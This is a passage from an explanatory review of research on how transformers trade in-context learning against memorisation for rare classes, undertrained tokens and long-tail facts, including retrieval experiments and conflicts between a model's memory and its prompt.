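The in-context predictor's loss does not depend on n in their model. But it has a minimum above zero if the prompt contains irrelevant labels, because they limit how sharply the predictor can distinguish between examples. Their illustration has ten possible labels and eight examples in the prompt. If one of the eight is irrelevant, their formulas imply that the weights start to predict better than the context somewhere between roughly 200 and 2,000 training examples of the item. Context would therefore work better for a valve spring with thirty slips, and the weights would work better for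 a bolt with thirty thousand. The comparison assumes that the model has already learned to use its prompt, and that prompts are equally informative about rare and common items.

A third argument is that a real transformer may not have to learn to look up each feature separately. In the theorem, practice on bolts doesn't help the model look up valve springs. But the task requires only one general skill, attending to tokens identical to the query. Suppose the model had a single match score for identical tokens, shared by all features, with every other match score fixed at zero. In the running example, gradient descent on that one number at a learning rate of 1 would bring the loss to 0.01 in about 50 steps for the dominant feature and about 190 for rare features. Rare features would take about 4 times as long, instead of 400 times. The model could even look up a feature that had never been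 the query in training.

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a shared skill. The skill would also work only if the network represented rare tokens well enough to match two copies of the same token and tell them apart from other tokens. The theorem assumes this by giving every feature, however rare, its own fixed vector at a right angle to all the others.

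## When classes are rare in training, does a model use its context or its weights?

Larger transformers learn a general skill of looking things up in the prompt, and rare items in the training data help them learn it. In May 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. The models learned to read labels from the prompt, even for characters they had never seen in training. They did this best when training contained many rare classes, but a strong skew toward a few common classes largely prevented it.

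### Two ways to get the same label

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training prompt consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and a query image whose label the model must predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorize the labels, unlike in Huang and colleagues' set-up, where they change with every prompt.

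In some prompts, called "bursty", the query's character appears three times among the eight images, so the model can copy its label. A second character also appears three times, so that the model can't rely on giving the most frequent label. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea to language tasks and likewise finds that contrast within a prompt separates in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels. In the remaining prompts, the images are chosen at random, and the model usually has to recall the label from memory.

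Text is bursty too. Most documents don't contain the term "valve spring", but a document that contains it once will probably contain it again. A term can therefore be rare in the training data as a whole but common in the few documents that contain it.

The tests of context use and memory described earlier show which method a trained model has learned. The context test gives the model four drawings of each of two new characters and compares only its scores for their two labels, so guessing is right half the time. In the memory test, a guess among 1,600 labels is right 0.06 percent of the time.

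### More bursts and more classes

The larger the share of bursty prompts in training, the better the models used context and the less they memorised. With 90 percent of prompts bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 also improved context use and reduced memorisation. Increasing the number to 12,800, by rotating and mirroring the characters, improved context use further.

Fewer examples per class only partly explain the weaker memory. Even after the same number of exposures to each class, the model with 1,600 classes had memorised much less. The result for 12,800 classes may also have a second cause. Some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so the model saw identical shapes with different labels. In another experiment, giving each class several possible labels was enough to strengthen context use. Each class kept the same label within a prompt but not between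 prompts, so the model could rely only on the prompt for the right label.

Adding random noise to the images, so that no two copies of a character were identical, also tended to make the model use its context more and memorise less. This was surprising because noise makes the whole task harder, but it hampered memorising more than looking things up in the context.

In-context learning depended on the architecture as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and has no attention, never did better than chance on the context test, even though the researchers matched them to the transformers in depth and approximate size and tried many training settings.

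### When a few classes dominate

In their next experiments, Stephanie Chan and colleagues kept the 12,800 classes and the share of bursty prompts at 90 percent, but gave the classes Zipfian frequencies. They measured memory separately for the ten most common classes and for the rest.

When all classes were equally common, the models used context well and memorised nothing. At an exponent of 1, they used context well and also memorised the ten most common classes. As the exponent rose further, they lost the ability to use context. At every exponent, they recalled the other 12,790 classes no better than chance. An exponent of about 1 also describes word frequencies in many languages, which may help explain why language models can both use context and memorise. The best exponent could differ under other training conditions.

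In-context learning declines as the exponent rises above 1. The ten most common classes make up about 29 percent of the data at an exponent of 1 and 94 percent at an exponent of 2. At the higher exponent, a model that has memorised ten labels can answer nearly every query, so learning to use the prompt would hardly lower its loss. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* found that in-context learning did not emerge at all at an exponent of 2, even though the prompts always contained the answer.

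Skewed training data can therefore harm in-context learning too, but in a different way. A model that memorises classes fails on the rare ones but still recognises the common ones. If a model never learns to use the prompt, it cannot identify any unfamiliar character, however many examples the prompt contains.

The context test also makes the models trained at an exponent of 1 look better than they would be in use, because it counts only the two labels in the prompt. These models could use context but did not do so reliably, and they often gave a label that was not in the prompt. As a result, they scored lower, though still above chance, when the researchers counted all possible labels.

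The test also uses new characters rather than the rare ones from training, although scores were only slightly higher on training characters with reassigned labels. New characters share strokes with familiar ones, so the image-processing part of the network can represent them well, unlike a word whose embedding has had almost no training.

### Choosing the predictor with the lower expected error

Bryan Chan and colleagues explain why a model might use memory for common classes and context for rare ones. Their model has a predictor g that memorises and a predictor h that reads the context. In the simplest version, it uses only g for an input if g's expected loss on that input is no higher than h's, and only h otherwise.

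The memorising predictor improves with more training examples of an item. The leading term of its excess loss, given earlier, is ((C − 1)/2) × log(N_x)/N_x, where C is the number of possible labels and N_x is the number of those examples. For C = 10, this term is about 1.04 with 10 examples, 0.21 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

The context reader's loss depends instead on how many labels in the prompt differ from the correct one, and on how heavily the predictor can weight a matching example relative to a mismatched one. A constant B limits this ratio to at most e^(2√B), which is about 7.4 when B = 1. If only one of eight examples matches, the correct label then gets at most 7.4/(7.4 + 7), or 51 percent, of the weight, no matter how long the model trains.

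The table applies their bounds to prompts with eight examples, ten possible labels and B = 1, assuming that 99.9 percent of an item's training labels agree.

| Irrelevant labels out of eight | Loss of the context reader | Training examples at which memory becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.14 | about 200 to 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.13 to 0.70 | about 20 to 200 |
| 7 | 0.49 to 2.08 | about 30 at most |

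In Huang and colleagues' theory, match scores can grow without limit, so a model could eventually ignore irrelevant examples almost completely. Memory would then gain much less of an advantage.

The thresholds in the last column are numbers of examples, not shares of the data. A word that makes up one in a million tokens still appears about 300,000 times in a training set of 300 billion tokens. If a language model's thresholds were similar to those in the table, it could memorise facts about words that make up a tiny share of its training data.

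A model's loss on new data is unknown during training, but if the model predicts each example before learning from it, each prediction is a small test on new data. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that when standard gradient methods adjust both the memorising predictor and the choice between it and the predictor that uses the context, they perform nearly as well on average as the best memorising predictor. An extension of the proof covers the best choice between the two predictors. The analysis does not cover how hard it is to learn to read the context, which is the subject of Huang and colleagues' theorem.

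### Testing the rule on transformers

To check whether real transformers follow this rule, the same researchers created ten classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. Five common classes supplied 90 percent of the queries and five rare ones supplied the rest, so a query was nine times as likely to come from a given common class as from a given rare one. Each prompt held one labelled example, which belonged to the query's class 90 percent of the time. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on datasets of 64 to about a million prompts.

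They then tested the models on prompts with shifted labels, so that each answer showed whether the model had used the prompt or its weights.

With moderate noise in the inputs, models trained on smaller datasets learned to use context. As the datasets grew, the models switched to using their weights, first for common classes and later for rare ones, so at intermediate sizes a single model used its weights for common classes and context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, the models kept using context at larger dataset sizes, because each rare class had fewer examples.

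Two additional transformers provided estimates of how well memorising and using context could each work. One trained only on prompts without the answer, so it had to memorise, and the other trained only on prompts with the answer. The main model tended to stop using context at about the dataset size where the memorising transformer caught up with the other. With twice as much noise in the inputs, the memorising transformer never caught up, and the main model kept using context even with the largest dataset.

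When prompts had four examples and only one was relevant, the transformer did not learn to use the examples, even for the rare classes. Finding the relevant one was apparently harder than memorising the labels.

The experiment with Omniglot had 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. The models never used context for the common characters. They used it for the rare ones at first, then gradually stopped. After 100,000 updates, a typical rare character had been the query about 200 times, a count the common characters reached within the first 200 updates.

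One result contradicts the rule. With very noisy images, models trained on larger datasets stopped using context, even though the memorising transformer never did better than the one trained to use context. Which method a transformer uses must therefore depend on more than expected error.

### Eight people and a made-up city

Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested whether newly memorized answers can override the prompt in a real language model. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. Four paired real names with real cities, and four used invented names and cities such as "Trrrrqe" and "Qtbnaaa". The fine-tuned model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones.

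The researchers then told both models before each question that the person lived in "Kjheergg", another invented city. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the city it had memorised twice, and produced a different made-up name twice.

This experiment shows that training a fact into the weights can stop a model from following its prompt. It used only eight questions and one small model, so it provides little evidence about how often this happens. It also did not vary how often the model saw each fact, so it cannot show whether frequent facts override the prompt more than rare ones do.

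### How memory slows the learning of context use

Comparing expected errors shows whether context or weights work better for a model that can use both, but a model that memorises quickly may never learn to use its context. Musat and colleagues calculated how strongly memory interferes with learning to use context in a two-layer transformer that predicts the second word of a pair.

In their model, each common word has a usual partner, as "Turing" might be for "Alan". For a fraction f_v of the queries about common words, the right answer is a different partner, which the prompt provides. Rare words have no usual partner and make up a fraction f_r of all queries. Memory therefore gives the right answer on a fraction (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of all queries.

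The model first memorises the usual partners, which requires changing its weights in only one direction. Using the prompt requires changes in three directions. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, the second finds an earlier copy of the queried word, and the third outputs the word that followed that copy. Together they form an induction head, the best-known mechanism for in-context learning. When the researchers removed everything except these three components from a trained model, it scored 75 percent on the context test, compared with 77 percent for the complete model. With only two of the three, it scored 5 percent or less.

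Once memory works on its share of the queries, those queries produce almost no error and therefore almost no gradient. The gradient that teaches the model to use context is then multiplied by

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v.

When rare words make up 10 percent of the queries, the gradient falls to 10 percent of its original size if common words always have their usual partner, but only to 28 percent if a fifth of the queries about common words require a different partner.

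This formula also roughly accounts for the experiments with Zipfian characters. Suppose the model handles the ten most common characters from memory and labels never vary. The factor is then almost 1 when all classes are equally common, 0.71 at a Zipf exponent of 1 and 0.06 at an exponent of 2. The formula explains why context use survives a moderate skew but not a strong one, though the fit is only qualitative because the formula is for a much simpler model.

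Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones, the gradient toward context use is about b times as large as with a single copy. Three copies of each relevant pair could therefore offset much of the reduction in this gradient when few queries are about rare words.

In Huang and colleagues' theorem, rarity is a handicap because the model has to learn to look up each feature separately. In Musat and colleagues' theory, the model uses one lookup skill for all words, so practice on any rare word improves lookup for the others too. Common words stop providing this practice once the model has memorized their partners, so most of the remaining practice comes from rare words. But rare words never recur in this theory, so the model can never answer queries about them from memory, and the theory can't describe what happens when a model does.

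In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) describe the competition between memorising and using context as a race. They trained a transformer with one layer of attention on K item-label pairs, using prompts of 100 examples that always included the queried item. The model memorised the pairs when K was far below about 10,000, and learned to use context instead when K was far above it. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights could end up doing either.

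One might think that the network simply runs out of room to memorise. In this network, however, the deciding factor is speed, because a larger number of pairs takes longer to memorise and leaves more time for the lookup skill to develop. Early in training, that skill grows at a rate proportional to

c₁/N,

where N is the number of examples in the prompt and c₁ is the average probability that the memorising part of the network gives to the wrong label. With two possible labels, c₁ starts at about one half and falls as memory improves. If it reaches zero before the lookup skill has formed, the skill never forms.

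### Repeating items in training

Repetition within a prompt can help context use win this race. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a task in which only one of T tokens matters, each token being a list of d numbers. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. In a simplified model, the length of the flat stretch is proportional to

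T√d/B,

where B is now the number of copies of the relevant token. Three copies cut the wait to a third. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the wait shrank in proportion to B^0.8 instead, so three copies would cut it to about 42 percent.

Repetition across prompts also sped up early learning. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with the same special token in a fraction p of the training prompts, a form of training skew. According to their formula, using the special token in half of the prompts shortens the flat stretch to about a quarter of its length when d = 64. The model also learns sooner on prompts without the special token, because practice with that token helps it learn which position to attend to. Later in training, however, the model learns more slowly than it would have without the skew, and more realistic models may overfit the repeated item.

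Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, found that exact copies in the prompt encourage context use more than burstiness does. In the usual bursty prompts, the query's character appears in three other drawings. When the researchers replaced these with copies of the query image, the model's context use became stronger and faded less, and its recall from its weights did not get worse. A single copy was enough. Recognising an identical image is easy, so the model can learn to connect images with their labels before it has learned to recognise different versions of the same thing.

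On three other image collections, including the CIFAR-100 photographs, ordinary bursty prompts produced no in-context learning, but prompts with exact copies did. Bratulić and colleagues also found many exact repetitions in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, which may be one reason language models learn in context without special training.

They also made memorising harder by giving the query another class's label in 20 percent of prompts. Any other examples of the query's class in the same prompt received the same new label, so the prompt remained reliable. In-context learning then emerged with as few as 200 classes, where it had been absent before. This matches Musat and colleagues' formula, in which a larger f_v strengthens the gradient toward context use.

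*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that, in models with linear attention, copying exercises improve retrieval from the prompt but worsen language modelling when they replace normal training. The paper therefore tries a milder approach, repeating some sentences within otherwise ordinary text.

### Why in-context learning can fade

A class that makes up a small share of the training data still accumulates examples as training continues. In Bryan Chan and colleagues' model, the memorising predictor's expected loss on that class keeps shrinking, while the context reader's loss cannot fall below a certain level. The model switches from context to memory once the memorising predictor has the lower loss, which happens later for rarer classes. Ordinary language-model training also gives memory a lasting advantage, because the beginning of a document has no useful context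 before it.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports that context use fades even when every prompt contains the answer, which makes the fading harder to explain. The 2022 experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before context use reached its peak. In runs of up to 50 million steps, context use rose, peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, so the decline could not be seen from the loss alone.

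Models' use of context declined more slowly when classes were rarer. With the same total number of images, a model trained on 12,800 characters with 20 images each kept using context longer than one trained on 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Class frequencies that followed a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 also delayed both the peak and the decline. The researchers suspect that learned weights gain a slight advantage because softmax attention never falls entirely on the matching examples.

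Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning may give way to a strategy that still uses the prompt, rather than to pure memory. After in-context learning declined, their two-layer transformer did barely better than chance if the correct label was missing from the prompt. If the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7 percent of the time. The model had memorised which label belongs to which character and used the prompt only to narrow the choice. A wholesaler's model of this kind that had memorised a price of 9 dollars for the valve spring would answer 9 if both 4 and 9 appeared on the slips, even if the spring's own slip now listed 4.

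The two methods share much of their machinery. The second layer of attention hardly changed during the switch, while the first layer stopped attending to the preceding token and began attending to the current one. Early in training, the later method's slow development even helps in-context learning emerge. Singh and colleagues made in-context learning persist by using the same drawing of a character in the context and the query, which agrees with Bratulić and colleagues' finding that exact copies reduce fading.

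Bryan Chan and colleagues also found that in-context learning does not always fade during training. When the prompt held only one example and it was always relevant, their models still used context after millions of steps. With two examples, one of them irrelevant, a model trained on Omniglot lost only part of its ability to use context.

Errors in the labels can favour either copying from the prompt or relying on memory. Suppose that 10 percent of labels are wrong, and that memory is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. Copying is never wrong if the label in the prompt and the expected answer always share the same error, but copying from a single example is wrong 18 percent of the time if the errors are independent.

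Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can also preserve context use, but the effect depends on which weights are penalised. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, a moderate penalty on all weights seemed to stop the decline in context use. Penalising only the feed-forward layers or the image-processing network also reduced the decline, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Nguyen and Reddy made context use fade by penalising the attention layer more heavily than the memorising part of their network. Both results make sense if training gradually shifts the model away from whichever method incurs the larger penalty. The penalty on all weights left the models with little or no memory of the characters. In those experiments, only stopping training at the right time produced a model that could use both its context and its weights.

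## Can a language model use a rare word or fact once it is in the prompt?

Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that a network can always recognise two copies of the same token in its prompt. But a language model has to learn its embeddings, and it may learn a poor one for a rare token, which no prompt can correct.

Rare facts are a different problem from rare words. A question about who founded a small company may contain only common words, so the model can interpret it and lacks only the answer, which a passage in the prompt can supply.

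### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together. Developers usually build this vocabulary from a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that some tokens therefore rarely or never occur in the model's training data.

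To find these undertrained tokens, they first used the embeddings to pick out the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary. They then tested these candidates with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counted as undertrained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 percent. Typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the whole vocabulary failed this test.

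The failures are more common when a model's tokenizer and training data come from different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and training data come from the same text collection, failed on 10 of 993 suspicious tokens. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and it failed on 178. The best-known undertrained token, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 passed the test on it, but GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary and was trained on other text, failed.

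The input embedding of an undertrained token stays near its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training penalizes large weights. Output embeddings, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, change at every training step. Tokens that are never the correct next token all get much the same updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, so in those models these tokens' input embeddings are similar too.

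A small calculation shows how this could misdirect attention. In the running example with 100 features, identical tokens have a match score of 8 and different tokens have a score of 0, so a rare feature receives 94 percent of the attention. Now suppose that two undertrained tokens have vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9. A query for one then matches the other with a score of 7.2. If the prompt contains equally many copies of both, 31 percent of the attention that the pair receives goes to the wrong token.

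Undertrained tokens still cause problems in recent models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten models and counted an entry as a "glitch token" if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 12 and 20 percent of entries failed at least one test. This category is much broader than undertrained tokens, since a model can be well trained on a word and still miscount its letters. But glitch tokens also disrupted plain copying. When asked to copy text containing one, five of the models did so correctly only 39.5 percent of the time on average.

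Their repair replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same string, without changing the model's weights. It searches for the combination that the model handles best. This fixed 85 percent of glitch tokens, or 82 percent when only the repetition test counted. Undoing just the tokenizer's last merge fixed about 40 percent in the three models where they tried it. The repair doesn't change the prompt's text, so these failures come from how the model represents the token, not from anything missing in the prompt.

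### Rare words made of common pieces

This problem is less severe for most rare words, because a tokenizer builds them from smaller pieces that occur often elsewhere. If the wholesaler invents a new part number, the tokenizer will split it into common fragments. The model can match a new combination of well-trained tokens much more easily than a single token that rarely appeared in training.

Rarity can still make copying harder. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, gave the Pythia family of open language models a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the beginning of the first sequence again, which the models had to continue. The models could do this even though the sequences were almost certainly absent from their training data, but they did worse when the tokens were rarer. A pure copying procedure would work equally well for any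 tokens. The gap in performance between common and rare tokens tended to level off as training went on.

Rare words also make grammar harder for language models on average. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, written with either common or rare words. Accuracy fell with rare words in every model, even when the researchers compared only sentences with similar numbers of tokens, so the extra pieces that tokenizers split rare words into don't explain the drop. But when a relative clause stood between a subject and its verb, all seven base models chose the right verb form more often with rare words, perhaps because common words bring misleading associations.

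A single example in the prompt can help with a word's meaning. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested whether small models trained on 10 or 100 million words could tell sensible uses of a word from senseless ones. It put one training sentence containing the word before each test sentence. For words that had occurred fewer than eight times in training, nearly all the models improved, one of them by 10 to 13 percentage points. For more common words, the added sentence significantly lowered accuracy. The added sentence was already in the models' training data, so the gain came from having it in the prompt.

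Ordinary text gives models many chances to copy in this way. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens that models predict well even though they follow a kind of context that was very rare in training. In 61 percent of these cases, compared with 11 percent in the rest of the text, the preceding token had appeared earlier in the same text with the same continuation, so a model could have predicted the token by copying. These cases were selected because the prediction succeeded, so they show how models succeed in rare contexts but don't measure how often they fail.

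### Does the lookup work for any token at all?

Anand and colleagues (June 2024, revised 2025) proposed a strict test of whether a model's use of context depends on what it knows about a token, in which they replace the token's embedding with a random one. If the model can still complete a task in the prompt, they call this structural in-context learning. If it succeeds only with the ordinary embeddings, they call it conditional in-context learning. The theory's lookup is close to the structural kind, except that it has to be trained on each feature separately.

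Their first test concerns parts of speech. A reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective without knowing either word. To see whether a language model can do the same, the researchers used the MultiBERTs, retrained versions of Google's BERT model with copies saved throughout training. They trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors for words in real sentences. Then they applied it to sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy".

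The classifier did well on the random tokens early in training, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell to chance. Meanwhile, the network came to rely more on the words themselves. In scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog", it increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective, regardless of its position. Context also added less and less to what the embeddings already contained, and its contribution shrank faster for the most common words than for the rarest.

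The classifier was trained only on familiar words, so it might have missed information that the network stored in another form for unfamiliar ones. A test on Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem by using the model's own answers. The model had to complete the syllogism "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are ...". With ordinary letters, it learned to prefer Z to Y almost every time. When an unseen token replaced X, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

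The result shows that an unfamiliar token can make a model fail at a simple inference that doesn't depend on the token's meaning. It doesn't prove that the model could no longer find the unseen token, because a model that found the earlier "all X are" and copied the next word would answer Y and also score below chance.

### Skew and the loss of rare tokens

Anand and colleagues trained a small six-layer network on an artificial language so that they could vary the skew directly. The language had 10,000 tokens, used as nouns and adjectives. Each input was a short sentence, such as "is happy dog" or "dog is happy", followed by one of its content words. If that word was the noun, the network had to answer with the adjective and then the noun twice, as in "happy dog dog". If it was the adjective, the network had to repeat the adjective three times.

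The network could identify the noun from its position relative to "is", or memorise the class of every token. A tenth of the tokens could belong to either class, so memorisation alone could not solve every case. Without these ambiguous tokens, the network never learned to use context.

With ordinary training, accuracy on random tokens peaked early and then collapsed, whether the tokens were equally common or followed a Zipfian distribution. Most of the networks could still use context for tokens they knew. But at a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the networks memorised the common tokens and failed almost completely on the rarest, even though their overall accuracy was nearly perfect. If all 10,000 tokens share one distribution with that exponent, the rarest tenth make up only about 0.04 percent of draws.

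The embeddings suggest why. After ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from where random embeddings lie. The networks lost their ability to handle random tokens at about the time when a token's class became identifiable from its embedding. The later layers apparently came to rely on this information. A rare token whose embedding has barely moved from its starting point lacks it, even when the sentence makes the class obvious.

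The handicap here is that the network has practiced plenty, but on tokens that look different from the rare one, whereas in Huang and colleagues' theory it lacks practice.

### Erasing the embeddings on purpose

Anand and colleagues' remedy builds on active forgetting, which other researchers had developed to make language models easier to adapt to new languages. At fixed intervals during training, every 1,000 steps in the main experiment, the procedure replaces all token embeddings with new random values and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

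Each reset erases what the network has stored in its embeddings but not what the later layers have learned. The network can therefore make lasting progress only by learning to handle tokens whose embeddings contain no information. In the artificial language, active forgetting led to near-perfect accuracy on random tokens at every level of skew. But the network could no longer memorise anything about individual tokens, which it needs to do when the context doesn't determine the answer.

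Temporary forgetting stops the resets after a chosen number of steps and then lets the embeddings train as usual. The embeddings of common tokens soon become informative. Those of rare tokens stay close to their random starting values, but the later layers have already learned to work with such values. At an exponent of 1.5, accuracy on the rarest tokens rose from near zero to near perfect, while the network still used memory for the common ones. A penalty on large weights, which had helped preserve ordinary context use in earlier experiments, did not have this effect.

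The number of steps before the resets stop controls the balance between using context and using learned weights. If the resets go on for very long, the network relies on context for everything. If they stop too soon, the ability to handle random tokens sometimes disappears again. The researchers searched for good settings separately for each distribution, and a user would probably have to do the same.

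Temporary forgetting makes the rest of the network less dependent on how well the embeddings have been trained. The re-balancing methods described earlier instead show rare tokens more often or give them more weight in the loss.

A variant works on an already trained model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about a tenth of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy on the syllogism rose from 2 percent to 92.7 percent with an unseen token and fell from 93.3 percent to 92.3 percent with ordinary letters. Fine-tuning on the same text without the random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens far below chance.

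These results show that the weakness is not built into transformers. But they come from small networks and one simple reasoning task, and the researchers had not tried temporary forgetting when pretraining a large language model.

### Recalling rare facts from memory

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in models' training data that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

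People who could read the relevant background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the model had not known those answers even with the documents. This is good evidence that relevant documents in the training data cause the higher accuracy.

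Much larger models still show the pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without access to sources. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it existed as described and fitted the topic. For 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

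That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much rarity affects memory. To give ten good references on rural school dropout, a model has to recall nearly a third of everything published on it, while on climate change it can give the ten it has memorized best. The number of publications is also only a proxy for how often a topic occurs in the training data, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect.

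Larger models do handle rarer topics better. In the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 of the models, a tenfold increase in size makes up for a topic being roughly 1,600 times less common. By the same formula, a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This extrapolation is very uncertain, but putting the information in the prompt clearly costs less than training a model that large.

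### What a supplied passage changes

Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy improved dramatically, especially on rare facts. The models then did worse on common facts, which have many relevant documents, than on rare ones. People showed the same reversal. Questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler once the reader has the right text, so the reversal doesn't mean that models read better about rare subjects.

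In practice, someone has to find the relevant passage before it can go in the prompt. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) asked models to complete facts such as where a person studied or who founded a company. They then repeated the test with evidence drawn from the ten Wikipedia passages ranked highest by their search method. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, and the gap in percentage points.

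| Model | Evidence in prompt | Common facts | Mid-frequency facts | Rare facts | Gap, common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 38.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 60.8 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 51.0 | 28.0 | 11.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 63.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 9.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | No | 57.2 | 38.4 | 16.2 | 41.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | 67.4 | 69.2 | 56.8 | 10.6 |

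The evidence removes about three quarters of the gap in error rate between rare and common facts in each model. Mixtral gets rare facts wrong about twice as often as common ones without the evidence, and about 1.3 times as often with it. Even with the evidence, it still gets 43 percent of rare facts wrong.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the search. Alam and colleagues measured a fact's frequency by how often its two names appear in the same sentence in Wikipedia, which is also the source of the passages. A rare fact therefore has fewer passages for the search to find. The prompts also contained summaries of the passages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote these summaries and may have left out some details or added facts from its own training.

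Search systems also have trouble with rare names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that systems that search by comparing learned vectors systematically miss some entities, and argues that retrieval can't close the gap until those entities become easier to find. Such a system stores its knowledge of names in its weights, so rare names cause trouble during the search, before any text reaches the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues saw a milder dependence on frequency even with a search method that matches words.

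*NanoKnow* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of how well models use text in the prompt, because it counts how many documents in a known pretraining collection contain the answer to a question. Without a passage in the prompt, accuracy was more than twice as high for frequently seen answers as for rarely seen ones. When the prompt included a passage from that collection, accuracy still rose with frequency, but much more slowly. Having seen an answer often in training thus seems to help a little even when the model is given the text, although frequently seen answers might also come with clearer passages.

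Adding a passage to the prompt can help a model with rare facts but interfere with common ones. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tests models on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right database entry. In models that answer without reasoning first, a keyword search raised accuracy on groups of rare entities by 8 to 13 points. On common entities, the search results could lead the models away from answers they would have gotten right without them. Models that reasoned before answering gained about 12 points on rare entities and 1.7 on the full test set.

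### When the prompt contradicts memory

If the wholesaler changes its prices, the clerk wants the model to use the price on the new slip instead of the one it learned in training. The model learned the bolt's price more strongly than the valve spring's, so one might expect it to give the old price more often for the bolt.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked a 2023 finding by Yu and colleagues that models answer from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries. They gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about that country's capital. The finding clearly held in 17 of the models. Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-14B or in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested.

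The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the Pythia models, which mostly did show the effect, were trained on 300 billion. Even a rarely mentioned country may appear often enough in 36 trillion tokens for a model to learn its capital well. Capitals are also a weak test of rare facts. Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate frequency from general word counts instead of the models' own training data, and this could hide an effect.

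Other details of the prompt mattered more than frequency. Rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that when a false passage is coherent, models almost always give its answer.

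On capitals, further training after pretraining made the Qwen3 models rely on memory 10 points less often on average, but it made the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 rely on memory 41 points more often. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that models still draw on both memory and a passage when told to use only one of the two.

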